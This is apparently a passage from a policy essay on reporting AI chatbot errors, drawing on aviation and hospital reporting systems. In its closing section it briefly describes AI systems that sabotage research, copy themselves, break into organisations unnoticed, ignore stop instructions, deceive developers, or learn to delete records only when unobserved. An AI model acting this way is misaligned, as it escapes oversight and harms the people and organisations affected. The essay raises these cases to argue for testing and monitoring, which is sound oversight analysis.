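A hospital that reports a chatbot's mistake may also reveal its own mistakes. If the pharmacist had missed the methotrexate error and a patient had died, the report could have become evidence in a lawsuit against the hospital. American aviation and health care have dealt with this problem differently.

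In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

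The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a reporting programme, and in 1976 it put NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, in charge of collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove names before sharing the information, and they send alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

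People now send NASA about 100,000 reports a year. NASA doesn't verify most of them and can't use them to calculate how often something happens, but the reports can still expose a confusing procedure before it causes a crash.

Hospitals can voluntarily send their analyses of errors to patient safety organisations, which Congress authorised in 2005. These organisations study reports from many hospitals and advise them. Federal law keeps most of this material confidential and out of lawsuits, but this protection doesn't cover the original medical records or excuse hospitals from making reports that other laws require.

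These organisations would be well suited to pooling reports about chatbots, because they already handle medical errors and employ people who understand them. But their confidentiality rules could make it harder to get a chatbot fixed. The rules let hospitals share protected material with the maker of an FDA-regulated product, and general chatbots usually aren't FDA-regulated. A hospital could instead send the chatbot's developer a version without identifying details, or the original conversation, which it doesn't have to put into the protected system.

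NASA's model fits people who fear punishment by a regulator, while the patient safety model fits institutions that fear lawsuits. A reporting channel for general-purpose AI would need some of each, but neither should protect a developer that hides a known defect. The FAA offers immunity to pilots who admit mistakes but still requires airlines and manufacturers to fix their aircraft.

Insiders need different protection because they may be reporting their own employer. The AI Office opened an anonymous channel for them in November 2025, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026. It is unclear whether the pharmacist could use the channel, because Pingen describes a tool for people who work with AI developers, whereas the Commission's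 complaints page also mentions people who work with deployers.

### What a usable channel needs

The pharmacist's report should take a few minutes. The form could ask for the question, the answer, the time, the product's name and whether anyone was harmed. It should be the same for every developer and regulator, so the hospital doesn't have to work out who is responsible before it reports. The EU wants its incident reports to align with a common framework from the OECD, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*.

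The hospital can't be expected to know which model version it used. Developers could attach to each answer a code that identifies the model, the date of its last update and any hidden instructions added by the company that built the product. The pharmacist would copy the code into the form, or a report button would add it automatically. The developer could then find the version that gave the answer, even if a newer one had replaced it, as long as the developer had kept a copy.

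A central body also has to combine the reports and investigate them. It should include clinicians who can recognise a dangerous dose and engineers who can put the same question to the AI again, and it needs the authority to obtain logs from developers. A duty to reply to reports might have helped in the General Motors ignition case, because an official who had to write back to the Wisconsin trooper would have had to consider the trooper's conclusion.

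Usage figures would let this body estimate error rates and check whether fixes work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 hospitals together ask a chatbot 800 dosing questions a day. Pharmacists check every answer and find 12 dangerous ones in the first 60,000, or one in 5,000. The developer then announces a fix. If the error rate had not changed, the hospitals would have about a 5% chance of seeing no dangerous answers in the next 15,000 questions. Together they would ask that many in 19 days, while a single hospital asking 20 a day would need about two years.

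The developer could also repeat the original methotrexate question thousands of times in an afternoon. That would show whether the chatbot now answers that question correctly, but not whether it still makes the same mistake when a doctor words the question differently or asks about another weekly drug. Checking whether the repair worked requires both the developer's tests and the hospitals' records.

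### Cost, privacy, trade secrets and overload

Small hospitals have the strongest case for objecting to the cost, because many lack the staff to test the AI they already use. Gailmard and colleagues argue that a reporting system doesn't require massive new spending and can grow in stages. Their argument is more convincing for collecting reports than for investigating them. Developers could pay much of the cost, since they have the logs and profit from the product. The EU already lets the AI Office recover its supervision and enforcement costs from companies that break the rules.

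Privacy is harder to protect in a chatbot report than in one about a car. The methotrexate conversation may contain a patient's age, diagnosis and other medicines, and removing those details could also remove what caused the error. The hospital could send a shortened version to the shared database and keep the original for investigators. Developers can use automated tools to count dosing questions and publish only the total, so nobody needs to read the conversations to calculate a rate.

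Companies may object that their usage figures and internal instructions are trade secrets. Some of that information has commercial value, but an investigating body can see it without publishing it. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Complete secrecy also has drawbacks, as the missing totals in NHTSA's filing on Waymo's school bus repair show. A regulator could publish rates in broad ranges while keeping exact usage figures confidential.

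Overload is the most serious practical objection. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users. If one in 100,000 filed a report each week, that would be more than 10,000 reports a week about one product, several times what NHTSA receives about every vehicle in the United States. The AI Office may struggle with a much smaller number. A report by the think tank Pour Demain judged its planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

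A reporting channel for institutions would be easier to manage than one for every user. Hospitals, schools and election offices would send fewer reports, and their staff could check the facts first. The receiving body could group reports about the same error, investigate the most dangerous immediately and check a random sample of the rest. But people harmed in private conversations with an AI often have no institution to report for them, so the system would also have to accept complaints from the public.

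### Failures that outsiders can't report in time

All of these channels work best for failures that, like wrong doses, are visible, happen repeatedly and do limited damage each time. Some of the dangers that most worry AI researchers lack at least one of these features.

A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. A hospital doesn't encounter a model that is only used internally, so it can't notice if the model sabotages research or tries to copy itself. Outsiders may miss a failure even when it affects them. For example, the organisations that Claude models broke into didn't notice the break-ins.

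Concealed behaviour also makes reports harder to interpret. Suppose customers catch an AI agent deleting records, the developer retrains it, and complaints stop. The agent may have stopped deleting records, or it may have learned to delete them only when nobody is likely to notice. The checks that worked for Waymo's cars in Austin depended on cameras that the software could not avoid.

The first event reported may be a catastrophe, and the report would come too late to prevent it. A clean record would give people little reason to feel safe, because an event with a 5% chance of happening each year has a 60% chance of not happening for ten years.

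Disasters can have warning signs, as the United crew's near miss shows, and ordinary reports can reveal some of them. For example, a hospital whose AI agent keeps ignoring instructions to stop has found a weakness that could matter far more in a system with greater powers. But reports can warn of a severe failure only if it shares a cause with smaller failures that people can see. A model that competently helps one person make a biological weapon may produce no earlier failures that a hospital would recognise.

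California's narrow definition suits these dangers better than it suits medical mistakes. It covers a model that deceives its developer, even if no one is hurt. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, even if no incident has occurred.

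These rules still depend heavily on what developers look for and disclose. An employee may report a danger the company has hidden, but can't report one that nobody inside has noticed. Preventing such failures requires testing before a model gains access to important systems, monitoring that the model can't easily evade, and outside evaluators who can examine models before release.

Local reports can help regulators decide how much to trust a developer's claims. If hospitals repeatedly find that a developer's fixes for simple dosing errors don't work, regulators have a reason to check its claims about dangers that no hospital could detect.
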